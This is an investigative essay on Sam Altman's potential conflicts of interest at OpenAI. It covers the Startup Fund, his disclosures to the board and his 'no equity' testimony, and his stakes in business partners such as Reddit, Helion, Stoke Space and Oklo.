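The directors seem to have found out by accident. In Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book about Altman, as summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), a director overheard talk of the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, the concern was that money from the fund was not going to the investors who were supposed to receive it, and the board took months to learn who owned the fund.

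Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* quotes a similar story from a deposition in Musk's lawsuit, without naming the witness. In this version, entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked D'Angelo about possible conflicts in the fund. He wrote to the other directors, and Altman's ownership came out in the exchange that followed. Rude Vulture is a weak source, but its account fits Hagey's. If the account is right, D'Angelo, whose own company competed with ChatGPT, prompted the inquiry.

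Toner made the complaint public on a podcast in May 2024. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) summarises her complaint that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. It cited WilmerHale's finding that Altman's dismissal was not about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. That list does not include what Altman told the board, which was the subject of Toner's complaint.

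In the summer of 2023, around the time the directors began asking about the fund, Altman told The Information that his approach to conflicts was to avoid direct ones and "disclose everything". Mathews also quotes an OpenAI spokeswoman as saying in December of that year that he "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments". That assurance may not have covered the fund, because according to OpenAI it was not one of his investments.

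In its 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied Musk's allegation that Altman had withheld information about his holdings to hide conflicts from the board. This formal denial of a broad accusation does not establish that he told the directors about this fund. OpenAI also denied that Altman controls the fund or stands to profit from it. Hathaway had been in charge for a year by then, so the denial of control does not show whether Altman controlled the fund earlier.

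### How much the fund mattered to the dismissal

In May 2026, Toner and Tasha McCauley testified about what the board had not known. Toner told the jury that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley, in a recorded deposition, sorted the board's worries about Altman into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns raised by OpenAI's own senior leaders. She said that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could withstand pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed.

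The fund fits best under the first two of those categories, because the directors thought Altman should have told them about it. None of the categories was labelled conflicts of interest.

In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also lists the fund as one of about eight main grounds for the dismissal in Hagey's reporting. Another was that Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. He told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had exempted another model from safety review, but the head lawyer denied saying this. He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though McCauley had not said so. Mowshowitz considers this last claim alone sufficient grounds for dismissal.

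Sutskever's memos to the other directors ran to about seventy pages, and the first item on their list of Altman's patterns of behaviour was "Lying", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. The fund was probably a secondary cause of the crisis. It gave the directors another reason to distrust Altman, but several others, including alleged misstatements about safety, were more serious. Futurism traces the root of the crisis to the discovery about the fund, which may be right about when the crisis began.

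Much of this evidence comes from people who voted to remove Altman and had an interest in justifying the decision. Altman told the jury that the dismissal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. Bret Taylor, who joined the board after the crisis, testified that he had found nothing to warrant dismissal and that Altman had been "forthright" with him. Taylor could speak from experience only about the period after Altman's return, when the new board was already watching for this problem.

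### "No equity in OpenAI"

Toner complained that Altman owned the fund and that he said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The second claim can be tested separately from the first.

In May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate committee about regulating AI. Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance, had "no equity in OpenAI", and did the job because he loved it.

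This was true in the narrow sense. Altman held no OpenAI shares, and a spokesman told Massa and Galpotthawela that he had none of the profit-participation units that OpenAI gave employees in place of shares. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reports that he still held no direct equity three years later.

Altman has held indirect interests in OpenAI through two investment funds. He ran the startup incubator Y Combinator when he co-founded OpenAI, and on 12 May 2026 he confirmed in court that he has a stake in OpenAI through it, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He is a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund that owns part of OpenAI. He also held a small interest through a fund run by the venture firm Sequoia. He later sold it, and OpenAI said he had made that investment before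 joining full-time, according to News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims*.

Altman's share of Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI is not public. Gruber (2026) reports, from one unnamed source, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth just over $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Each 1% of that stake would be worth about $50 million. In December 2023, when OpenAI was worth about a tenth as much, the AI researcher Gary Marcus guessed that Altman's indirect stake might be worth tens of millions of dollars and argued that Altman should have disclosed it. Altman has called his interest negligible. That could be true relative to his fortune, which Forbes puts at $4 billion, even if most people would consider the sum enormous.

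Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman why he had not told the Senate. Altman replied that people understand what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds", according to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, which retells a TechCrunch report. Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief objecting to Molo's questioning, Tech Brew reports.

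Altman's defence has some merit, because a limited partner cannot vote OpenAI shares held by the fund or decide when to sell them. The witness quoted by Rude Vulture also recalled that OpenAI's website had mentioned the Y Combinator interest "for as long as I can remember", which makes deliberate concealment less likely. But Kennedy had asked about money, and a listener would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that Altman would get no richer if OpenAI succeeded. Altman could have corrected this with one more sentence.

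Altman can therefore defend the claim that he had no equity in OpenAI, but that is different from having no financial interest. If he told the board he had no financial interest, as Toner says, that was false because of his interest through Y Combinator, regardless of the Startup Fund's terms. If OpenAI's account is correct, the fund gave him no financial interest. The fund's ownership is better evidence that he left the board uninformed than that he stood to gain.

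### A conflict, a failure of disclosure, or both

Nobody has shown that the Startup Fund created a financial conflict for Altman. OpenAI has said repeatedly that he had no money in it and no claim on its profits. He said much the same under oath, and no document made public so far contradicts him.

Controlling the fund also gave Altman a different kind of conflict. If OpenAI had wanted to withdraw its name from the fund, change its terms or take it over, he would have been on both sides of the negotiation. The fund also complicated any decision to dismiss him, because the board might then have had to bargain with him to get it back. Nothing suggests that he used this as leverage in November 2023, and the conflict was modest compared with D'Angelo's over Poe.

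The case that Altman failed to disclose his ownership is stronger. It rests mainly on the former directors' word, but their accounts have been consistent, and OpenAI has explained why he owned the fund but has not shown that he told them. Any director could have found his ownership in public filings, but directors have little reason to check who owns a fund that carries their organisation's name, and the duty to disclose an interest falls on the person who has it. That duty applies even if the person makes no profit, because the other directors needed to know about the arrangement before they could ask whether Altman was making money from it.

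The fund's partnership agreement could settle most of the remaining uncertainty, because it should show who was entitled to the carried interest between 2021 and 2024 and whether OpenAI had the right to remove Altman as general partner. If he had given up the profits and OpenAI could replace him at will, his ownership was little more than a formality, though he should have mentioned it. Without a right to remove him, OpenAI's directors were overseeing a chief executive who could have kept control of its venture fund after leaving the company.

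## Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI

OpenAI says Altman had no claim on the Startup Fund's profits. He keeps the gains on his personal investments, however, and several of the companies he has backed sell to OpenAI, buy from it or work with it.

### How a contract can benefit the other company's shareholders

Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a startup that investors value at $1 billion, so his stake is worth $100 million. His employer then signs a large contract with the startup. Investors expect more revenue and value the startup at $1.5 billion when it next raises money. His stake is now worth $150 million, although nobody has paid him anything.

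Even a small contract with OpenAI can raise a startup's value. That value depends heavily on what investors expect, and the deal can persuade them that a demanding customer has examined the product and liked it. A company that buys from OpenAI could benefit from early access to a model or a lower price. If OpenAI buys a startup, the shareholders get a buyer for shares that might otherwise be hard to sell.

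Holding no direct equity in OpenAI can make this kind of conflict worse. Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $100 million, making OpenAI worth $100 million less and the supplier worth $100 million more. A chief executive with 5% of OpenAI and 1% of the supplier would lose $5 million and gain $1 million, so he would have reason to bargain hard. Without the OpenAI shares, he would gain $1 million. Boards of listed companies typically restrict top executives' outside investments and pay them partly in shares, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). OpenAI paid Altman a salary of $66,000 in 2024, and his indirect interest through Y Combinator is probably too small to change the calculation much.

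### Hydrazine, Apollo Projects and the credit line

Altman built much of his portfolio while he was at Y Combinator. By his own estimate, he and his venture funds have invested in more than 400 companies, according to *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, a June 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation. It valued the holdings he controlled at no less than $2.8 billion.

Altman made many of these investments through Hydrazine Capital and Apollo Projects. Hydrazine, a San Francisco venture firm he founded, invested his own money alongside that of others such as the investor Peter Thiel, according to The Information. He set up Apollo Projects with his brothers Jack and Max. Fortune (2024) estimated in March 2024 that $1.2 billion of his wealth was in Hydrazine's funds and $434 million was in Apollo Projects. More recent reports call Hydrazine a family office, a private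 firm that manages one family's wealth.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owns a percentage of Altman's family fund and has stakes in two startups that Altman backed, according to a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026), which cites disclosures at the Musk trial. If Altman stepped aside from a decision about one of those startups and left it to Brockman, the person deciding would still have a financial interest in the company.

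The Journal's 2024 investigation found that Altman had also used a credit line from JPMorgan Chase, his longtime personal bank, to put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. He pledged startup shares as collateral, Business Today reports. If a bank lends 30 cents for each dollar of pledged shares, an investor with $1 billion of shares could borrow $300 million. If the shares rose to $1.5 billion, he could borrow another $150 million without selling any. If they fell, the bank might demand repayment or more collateral. An investor who borrows this way therefore has a reason to care about the current value of his holdings, even if he does not plan to sell them for years.

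### The list shown in court

On 12 May 2026, during Altman's testimony, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. The list gave the fair market value of his holdings at 31 December 2025. The Star names all nine and gives values for four.

| Company | Business | Dealings with OpenAI | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
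| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | 2024 agreement on future electricity supply | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payments software | Handles payments in ChatGPT | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | Joint research on an AI model for designing proteins | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $10 billion computing deal | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | May 2024 content agreement | Sold by the end of 2025 |
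| Software Applications | AI software for Mac computers | OpenAI bought the company in October 2025 | Value not reported |
| Formation Bio (formerly Trialspark) | Drug development | Joint work on AI tools for drug development | Value not reported |
| Humane | AI devices | Used OpenAI's models in its wearable device | Value not reported |
| Lattice (legal name Degree) | Software for managing staff | Not specified | Value not reported |

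The four reported values add up to about $2.6 billion, roughly two-thirds of it from Helion. That total is out of date, because in June 2026 Helion (2026) announced that new investors had valued it at $15.5 billion, nearly three times its $5.4 billion valuation at the time of the trial.

The list may also be incomplete. A second Wall Street Journal investigation, from June 2026, identified more than 80 of Altman's holdings and found that at least ten of the companies had made deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). The 新智元 article is a polemic that describes OpenAI as Altman's personal cash machine, so its figures are more useful than its conclusions.

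Molo's list shows that Altman had a financial interest in OpenAI's business partners, but not that he arranged the deals or that OpenAI got poor terms. A larger stake also doesn't always mean a more serious conflict, because some companies depend on OpenAI far more than others. Stripe was worth $65 billion in mid-2024, according to Quartz, and has many other customers. If its work for OpenAI made it 1% more valuable, Altman would gain about $6 million. But a single OpenAI contract could double the value of a young company with little revenue.

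### Reddit

Altman was one of Reddit's first investors. Fortune reports that entities affiliated with him owned 8.7% of the company when it was preparing to list its shares in early 2024. His holdings were worth more than $600 million on the day of the listing that March.

Two months later, OpenAI and Reddit announced that OpenAI would pay for access to Reddit's posts. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the deal. It was signing similar agreements with publishers such as the Financial Times and Dotdash Meredith to help train its models and to put more current material into ChatGPT. The Reddit agreement was worth $200 million, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2024) valued the data-licensing contracts Reddit had already signed at $203 million, so the OpenAI deal roughly doubled the total.

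Reddit's share price rose by about 10% after the announcement. If Altman's holdings were still worth $600 million, they gained about $60 million, though his own profit would have been smaller if outside investors in his funds owned some of the shares. If an 8.7% stake was worth $600 million, all of Reddit was worth about $7 billion, so a 10% rise added about $700 million, more than three times the value of the contract. Investors apparently valued the deal as a sign of Reddit's future prospects as well as for the money OpenAI had promised.

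When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder. It said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent board had approved it. A reader would naturally have assumed that Altman had stayed out of the negotiations.

His testimony two years later gave a different impression. Molo accused him of having an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said other people were in the room with him and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

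OpenAI's 2024 statement is consistent with this testimony if the chief operating officer managed the deal and Altman joined the mediation. But a recused person ordinarily stays out of the negotiation. When Molo asked what recusal had meant in OpenAI's dealings with Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By that definition, he could recuse himself from a deal and still negotiate it. The process he described with Reddit is better called disclosure followed by approval from disinterested directors. Delaware law allows that procedure if the directors know about the interested person's part in the negotiation.

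The distinction mattered here because OpenAI would benefit from a lower price and Reddit's shareholders from a higher one. A board can compare the final price with what other publishers receive, but it cannot easily tell whether a tougher negotiator would have got a lower one. The other people in the negotiations gave OpenAI some protection, though any who were its employees ultimately worked for Altman.

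The board may have had good reasons to send Altman anyway. He knew both companies well, and a lawsuit could have cost OpenAI more than a slightly generous contract. No public evidence shows that OpenAI overpaid. The board's records could show what the directors knew about the size of his stake and whether they considered sending someone else.

Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025. That removed the conflict from later dealings between the companies, such as a contract renewal, but not from the 2024 negotiation. Press accounts of the court exhibit do not give the dates or prices of his sales, so his profit from the rise in Reddit's share price in May 2024 is unknown.

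### Retro Biosciences, Stripe and Software Applications

Altman put $180 million into Retro, which is trying to extend healthy human life. OpenAI and Retro scientists developed an AI model that redesigns the proteins used to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that Altman was not directly involved in the work and that the company never made decisions based on his other investments. The statement does not cover who approved the project or whether the board reviewed it.

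By the end of 2025, Altman's stake in Retro was worth $258 million, $78 million more than he had invested. 新智元 credits the partnership with OpenAI with raising Retro's valuation. It may well have helped, because OpenAI has built research models for few young drug companies. But investors may also have responded to Retro's laboratory results, and nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributed.

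Stripe is less worrying, even though Altman's stake is larger. It is one of the world's main payment processors, and OpenAI could easily have chosen it without Altman's encouragement. A conflict could still affect the fees OpenAI pays, or whether OpenAI fairly considers competitors such as Adyen. Press accounts of the trial do not describe how OpenAI approved its dealings with Stripe.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about Software Applications, a small startup developing Sky, an AI assistant for Mac computers. When OpenAI announced the purchase in October 2025, it disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had a passive investment in the startup. It said that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had led the acquisition, and that the board's independent transaction and audit committees had reviewed and approved it.

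This procedure is stronger than the one Altman described for Reddit, because other executives negotiated the deal and committees of directors examined it. But Simo and Turley worked for Altman, and people are usually reluctant to tell their boss that a company he has invested in is overpriced. The committees' review was therefore more important than the choice of negotiators.

### The approach to Stoke Space

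In the summer of 2025, Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket company near Seattle developing a fully reusable launcher. He proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake, and his pitch included building data centres in space, according to Business Today's account of an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report. His family office, Hydrazine, already owned shares in Stoke, which had not been public.

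The article attributes the Hydrazine investment to Altman's husband, but GeekWire describes Altman as the investor. The difference may matter little legally, because Delaware's definition of a conflict includes family relationships.

A takeover of Stoke would have created a more direct conflict than the Reddit agreement did. Reddit's investors decided how much the content deal was worth, but OpenAI itself would have set the price of Stoke's shares. Any increase in that price would have gone to the shareholders, including Hydrazine.

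No deal followed. After the Journal began asking questions, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. Altman had called data centres in space "ridiculous" at a conference in New Delhi in February 2026. The remark surprised some of the people involved in the talks, though he may have changed his mind about the technology.

The episode also shows a gap in Altman's definition of recusal, which covers the decision to proceed and the approval of terms. Before a board reaches either stage, someone has chosen the company, approached it and assigned employees to the idea. A chief executive has unusual power over which company is chosen. OpenAI's directors could reject a bad offer for Stoke, but they might never learn about a better rocket company if nobody proposed it.

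OpenAI and Stoke have since gained another connection. *OpenAI's Kevin Weil joins Stoke Space board as rocket startup grows* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Weil, OpenAI's former chief product officer, joined Stoke's board in July 2026. This is weak evidence of Altman's influence, because Weil had advised Stoke's founders since they went through Y Combinator in 2020.

### Altman's and Taylor's defence

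Altman rejects the accusation of self-dealing, and told the jury that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested. He also testified that he donated $3.75 million when OpenAI began and later gave early employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that", Bloomberg reports. These gifts make it less likely that he joined OpenAI to get rich, but they have little bearing on whether a particular deal years later was fair.

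The size of his portfolio is a better defence. A person with stakes in more than 400 technology companies will own part of some of OpenAI's partners by chance, and nine companies are only about 2% of the total. But the $2.6 billion in the court exhibit is nearly two-thirds of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes estimates for him. Even if Forbes valued some of the holdings differently, a large part of his wealth depends on companies that deal with OpenAI.

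OpenAI considered buying Rain AI, a chip startup Altman had backed, but the acquisition failed and OpenAI later bought some of the startup's patents, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*. This is evidence that OpenAI does not automatically rescue his investments.

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, has continued to support Altman. In a statement quoted in the Journal's April 2026 report, Taylor said he saw every day "why Sam is so uniquely qualified" to lead the company. This praise of Altman's ability does not address the concern about his investments. Taylor's testimony that Altman had been forthright with him is more relevant, because directors can manage a conflict only if they know about it.

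Critics are concerned about more than whether Altman tells the board about his investments. The House Oversight Committee wrote that the purpose of an investigation was to prevent charitable money from being used to inflate the value of companies in which an executive or director has a stake. It did not present this as a finding. The trial in Musk's case did not resolve the matter either, because the case ended on the statute of limitations, without a ruling on the merits, according to National Law Review.

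Altman's critics and defenders disagree partly because little of the approval process is public. After his return in 2023, OpenAI's new board adopted a stricter conflict policy and assigned an audit committee to review directors' and officers' interests, but Business Today reports that the board never published the details. For most of the nine companies, outsiders cannot check who proposed the deal, who negotiated it or what the directors knew about Altman's stake when they approved it.

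## Altman's energy companies, Helion and Oklo

Altman's job at OpenAI and his private investments overlap most in electricity. OpenAI needs vast amounts of it for data centres, and he testified in May 2026 that "a huge percentage" of his time there goes into securing energy and computing power, according to GeekWire. His largest known investment is in Helion, a company near Seattle that hopes to sell electricity from nuclear fusion. He owns roughly a third of the company and chaired its board until March 2026.

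Helion has no revenue, as Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports, so its value depends on what investors expect it to sell. An agreement with a buyer as large as OpenAI could be one of the main reasons investors expect large sales.

### An unproven product

Fusion merges light atomic nuclei into a nucleus slightly lighter than its parts, and the missing mass becomes energy. Helion's machine forms a ring of plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, at each end of a cylinder and fires them at each other, as Deutscher explains in *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (2026). Magnets then squeeze the merged plasma until nuclei fuse. The reaction disturbs the magnetic field, which produces an electric current. Most competitors plan to make steam to drive a turbine instead, so Helion's design could be cheaper if it works.

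Helion's test machine, Polaris, has exceeded 150 million degrees Celsius, above the minimum of about 100 million that Fortune (2026) gives for commercial fusion. But as of March 2026, no private company had reached scientific breakeven, roughly the point at which the reaction releases as much energy as it took to start, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A power plant has to exceed breakeven because it loses energy at other stages. John Slough, the co-founder whose research Helion grew out of, left in 2018 over scientific and ethical disagreements about its engineering, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

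These doubts matter for the conflict because they make a Helion deal hard for OpenAI's directors to check. A board that hires a payments company can compare its fees with a competitor's. Google's agreement to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Helion rival, shows that a buyer without Altman's interests also thinks fusion is worth a contract, but OpenAI's directors can't judge from it whether Helion's machine will work. Altman knows Helion better than anyone else at OpenAI, and he owns about a third of it.

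### From the first investment to the 2024 agreement

Altman testified that he first invested in Helion in 2015. Business Today, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, dates his shareholding from 2014. Around that time Helion joined Y Combinator, which takes shares in the startups it accepts, so the two dates may refer to different holdings. Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. On either date, he did not first invest in order to profit from an OpenAI contract.

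Most of Altman's known spending on Helion came later, in 2021, when he put $375 million into a $500 million funding round while running OpenAI. It was the largest investment he had ever made in a startup, according to *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*.

In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, became Helion's first customer by agreeing to buy at least 50 megawatts. Altman had to bargain with Microsoft on OpenAI's behalf while Microsoft was one of Helion's two announced customers, along with the steelmaker Nucor. Nobody has shown that he went easier on Microsoft because of the Helion deal. Mark Molumphy, a corporate governance lawyer, told Latitude Media that the overlap raised a "host of possible issues" and called such ties a very big problem across Silicon Valley.

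Altman testified that he had already asked OpenAI's board, in late 2022, to explore working with Helion too, and that he vouched for it being a good deal. He was right to begin by taking the idea to the board. By contrast, former directors say he never told them he owned the Startup Fund. But his recommendation of Helion gave the directors a favourable view of the company before anyone without a stake had examined it.

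OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024. Altman told the jury that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He did not invent this account for the trial, since The Wall Street Journal had reported in June 2024, during the talks, that he had stepped aside from them. He said the agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, and that OpenAI had never bought or received any.

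Recusal on both sides could not fully remove Altman's influence, because OpenAI's negotiators worked for a company he ran and Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, answered to a board he chaired. Neither side needed instructions from him to know he would like the deal to happen. Directors with no ties to Helion could have compensated by hiring their own experts and having the negotiators report to them, but the public accounts of the agreement do not describe such an arrangement.

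### The $500 million proposal

Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion directly. Business Today reports that he wanted OpenAI to contribute about $500 million to a funding round of up to $1 billion, at a valuation of around $35 billion. Helion was then running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough in generating energy.

Altman had recused himself from formal decisions about Helion but still proposed the deal, as he had with Stoke Space. OpenAI employees who reviewed it doubted the technology was viable. Some avoided an internal chat channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. A board relies on staff to put such doubts in writing, so the employees' caution may have made the proposal harder to assess.

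OpenAI refused to invest, which is good evidence that Altman could not simply direct its money to his own companies, and that the doubts reached whoever made the decision. The House Oversight Committee (2026) nonetheless cites the proposal in an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of conflicts of interest.

While SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was completing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman also asked it to back Helion. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. Helion (2025) lists a SoftBank fund as a new investor in its January 2025 round, probably as a result of Altman's request.

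The request to SoftBank created a conflict even though OpenAI was not a party to the Helion deal. An investor who does a chief executive a personal favour may hope for better terms from his company, which in this case would be at OpenAI's expense. Because SoftBank's money went to Helion, OpenAI's directors had no transaction to approve. There is no public evidence that SoftBank received anything in return, and it may simply have thought Helion was a good investment.

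### What a higher valuation is worth to Altman

The court exhibit valued Altman's Helion stake at about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, when Helion's most recent valuation was $5.4 billion. These figures imply that he owned about 30.6% of the company, slightly less than the one-third that most reports mention.

Altman's percentage stake in Helion falls, or is diluted, whenever the company sells new shares. In June 2026 investors paid $465 million for new shares, and Helion put its value after the sale at $15.5 billion. The new shares therefore made up 3% of the company, and the existing shares were worth about $15.04 billion. Altman held 30.6% of the existing shares, worth $4.6 billion.

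The same method works for the rejected proposal, if the $35 billion valuation included the full $1 billion of new money.

| Funding round | Helion's value | Altman's share afterwards | Value of his stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $5.4 billion | 30.6% | $1.65 billion |
| Proposed, with about $500 million from OpenAI | $35 billion | 29.7% | $10.4 billion |
| June 2026, without OpenAI | $15.5 billion | 29.6% | $4.6 billion |

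These estimates assume that Altman neither bought nor sold shares after 2025, that Helion issued no other shares (to employees, for example), and that all its shares are worth the same. The last assumption probably makes the later figures too high, because the newest investors in a startup often get better terms than earlier ones. The gains are also on paper, since a large stake in a private company is hard to sell.

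Even so, the proposed round would have made Altman about $8.7 billion richer on paper, more than 17 times what OpenAI would have invested. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion. At the June price, those shares would have been worth roughly $220 million, $280 million less than OpenAI would have paid, although an investment by OpenAI might have pushed the June price higher.

The proposal may still have been sincere. Altman had already risked $375 million of his own money on Helion, and an investor who believed fusion was about to succeed might have thought $35 billion was cheap. Because his financial interest was so large, nobody else can tell how much of his enthusiasm came from the technology, and he may not have known himself.

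### The right to buy 50 gigawatts

OpenAI made a second agreement about electricity with Helion but did not buy shares. In March 2026 Axios reported that the companies were in advanced talks for OpenAI to receive an initial 12.5% of Helion's production, amounting to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. They had agreed only on a basic framework and had not chosen a site. Business Today reported the following month that OpenAI had obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. Altman confirmed the March agreement in court but said he was not familiar with its details, as one would expect if he had stayed out of the negotiations.

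A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt, and 50 gigawatts is roughly a tenth of average US electricity consumption. Helion's first plant, Orion, is designed to produce 50 megawatts, a thousandth of 50 gigawatts. If 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of Helion's output, the company would produce 40 gigawatts, as much as 800 plants of Orion's size.

The agreement could be good for OpenAI, because it gives OpenAI the right to buy power without obliging it to. If Helion succeeded and sold OpenAI 5 gigawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour below the market price, OpenAI would save almost $900 million a year. If Helion failed, OpenAI would lose little, unless it had paid for the right or turned down other suppliers. The price and most other terms are not public.

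Helion benefited sooner. Business Today reports that it cited the contract to prospective investors, and its valuation nearly tripled in the June round. OpenAI's agreement cannot explain all of that rise. Polaris had reached its record temperature, and *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) connects the investment with AI data centres' general demand for electricity. But if the agreement accounted for even a tenth of the increase, it was worth about $290 million to Altman before Helion had delivered any power.

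### New money and a later start

Thrive Capital, which led the June round, also invests in OpenAI and has close ties to Altman. A friendly investor might accept a high price, and the table's last row depends on that price. But Thrive was risking its clients' money, and several other new investors paid the same price per share, including Lux Capital and Bill Ford, the executive chairman of Ford Motor. Helion added $35 million in September, bringing the round to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*).

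On 22 October 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million for work on the high-voltage semiconductors that control its machines. In return, the government would receive non-voting shares at the price set in the June funding round, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026). The award still needs a final agreement, and neither side has given a date for one.

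If Helion sold shares to the government at the June price, Altman's percentage would fall to about 29%, but the value of his stake would not change. The government would own about 1.1% of Helion. It would pay a price that private investors set after Helion began telling them about its contract with OpenAI.

Helion had aimed to produce electricity from its 50-megawatt plant, Orion, by 2028, but now expects full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the company still plans to begin initial operations in 2028. The new date makes the figures from the March talks look very optimistic, because Helion would have to supply OpenAI with a hundred times Orion's full output in the same year that Orion reached full power.

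Delays also worsen Altman's conflict of interest. A supplier that is late and short of cash most needs a large customer or investor just when a cautious one would hold back. Altman had a duty as Helion's chairman to help it through such a period, but as an OpenAI director he also had a duty to make sure that OpenAI did not pay to help Helion unless it was in OpenAI's interest.

### Oklo

Altman also became chairman of Oklo in 2015. Oklo is developing small fission reactors, which split heavy atoms as existing nuclear plants do. In July 2023 Oklo announced plans to go public by merging with a shell company Altman had set up to take a business onto the stock market. The merger closed in May 2024, and Oklo's shares now trade in New York.

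Altman stepped down as Oklo's chair in April 2025. The stated reason was to make room for possible deals. Oklo is not among the nine companies in the court exhibit that had done business with OpenAI, so he apparently left before any deal existed.

Altman handled Helion differently. He was still its chairman when OpenAI signed the 2024 agreement, and he stayed for eleven months after leaving Oklo to avoid a similar conflict. He may have stayed because the 2024 agreement committed OpenAI to little. But he sat on the boards of both companies when they signed it, and his departure from Oklo suggests that he knew how to avoid that position.

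A deal with Oklo would also be easier for outsiders to examine. Because Oklo is listed, it must disclose significant transactions with its directors and largest shareholders, and its share price would show within hours how much investors valued an OpenAI contract, as Reddit's did. Helion is private, so its value becomes public only when it raises money, and by then other events may also have affected it.

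### Leaving the board but keeping the shares

Altman announced his departure from Helion's board on 23 March 2026, as Helion and OpenAI began to explore working together "at significant scale". Lamba (2026) reports that Altman considered holding both roles untenable and promised to stay out of any negotiations. He kept his shares. In a post quoted by Business Today (2026), he wrote, "From a governance perspective, this will make things easier for both companies."

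Altman was right that resigning from Helion's board would help. Suppose Helion's chairman, who is also an OpenAI director, knows that OpenAI would pay up to $90 per megawatt-hour. He has a duty to get Helion a high price and OpenAI a low one, so he cannot fully serve both companies, even if he owns no shares in either. He has the same problem if he learns in a Helion board meeting that the next machine is a year late. Resigning ended Altman's duty to Helion as a director, his vote on its contracts and his authority over Kirtley, but he still knew what he had learned about both companies.

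Resigning did not change Altman's financial interest in Helion. He owns nearly 30% of the company, so each $1 billion increase in the value of its existing shares still makes him about $300 million richer. His stake probably also gives him considerable influence over who sits on Helion's board, though his shares' voting rights are not public.

Shares also matter more than board seats under the federal tax on excess benefits. The tax rules would normally treat Helion as an OpenAI insider if OpenAI's insiders together held more than 35% of Helion's votes, and leaving the board doesn't change that calculation. Altman's stake alone is probably a few points short of the threshold, but Mathur also names Greg Brockman as a backer.

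A resignation can make a questionable deal more likely. At both Oklo and Helion, the stated reason for Altman's exit was to allow deals, and a deal with OpenAI could raise the value of shares he held. With him off the supplier's board, a deal appears less conflicted to directors, lawyers and future stockholders, although he stands to gain just as much from it. That is acceptable if OpenAI's other directors examine the deal as closely as they would have before he left the supplier's board.

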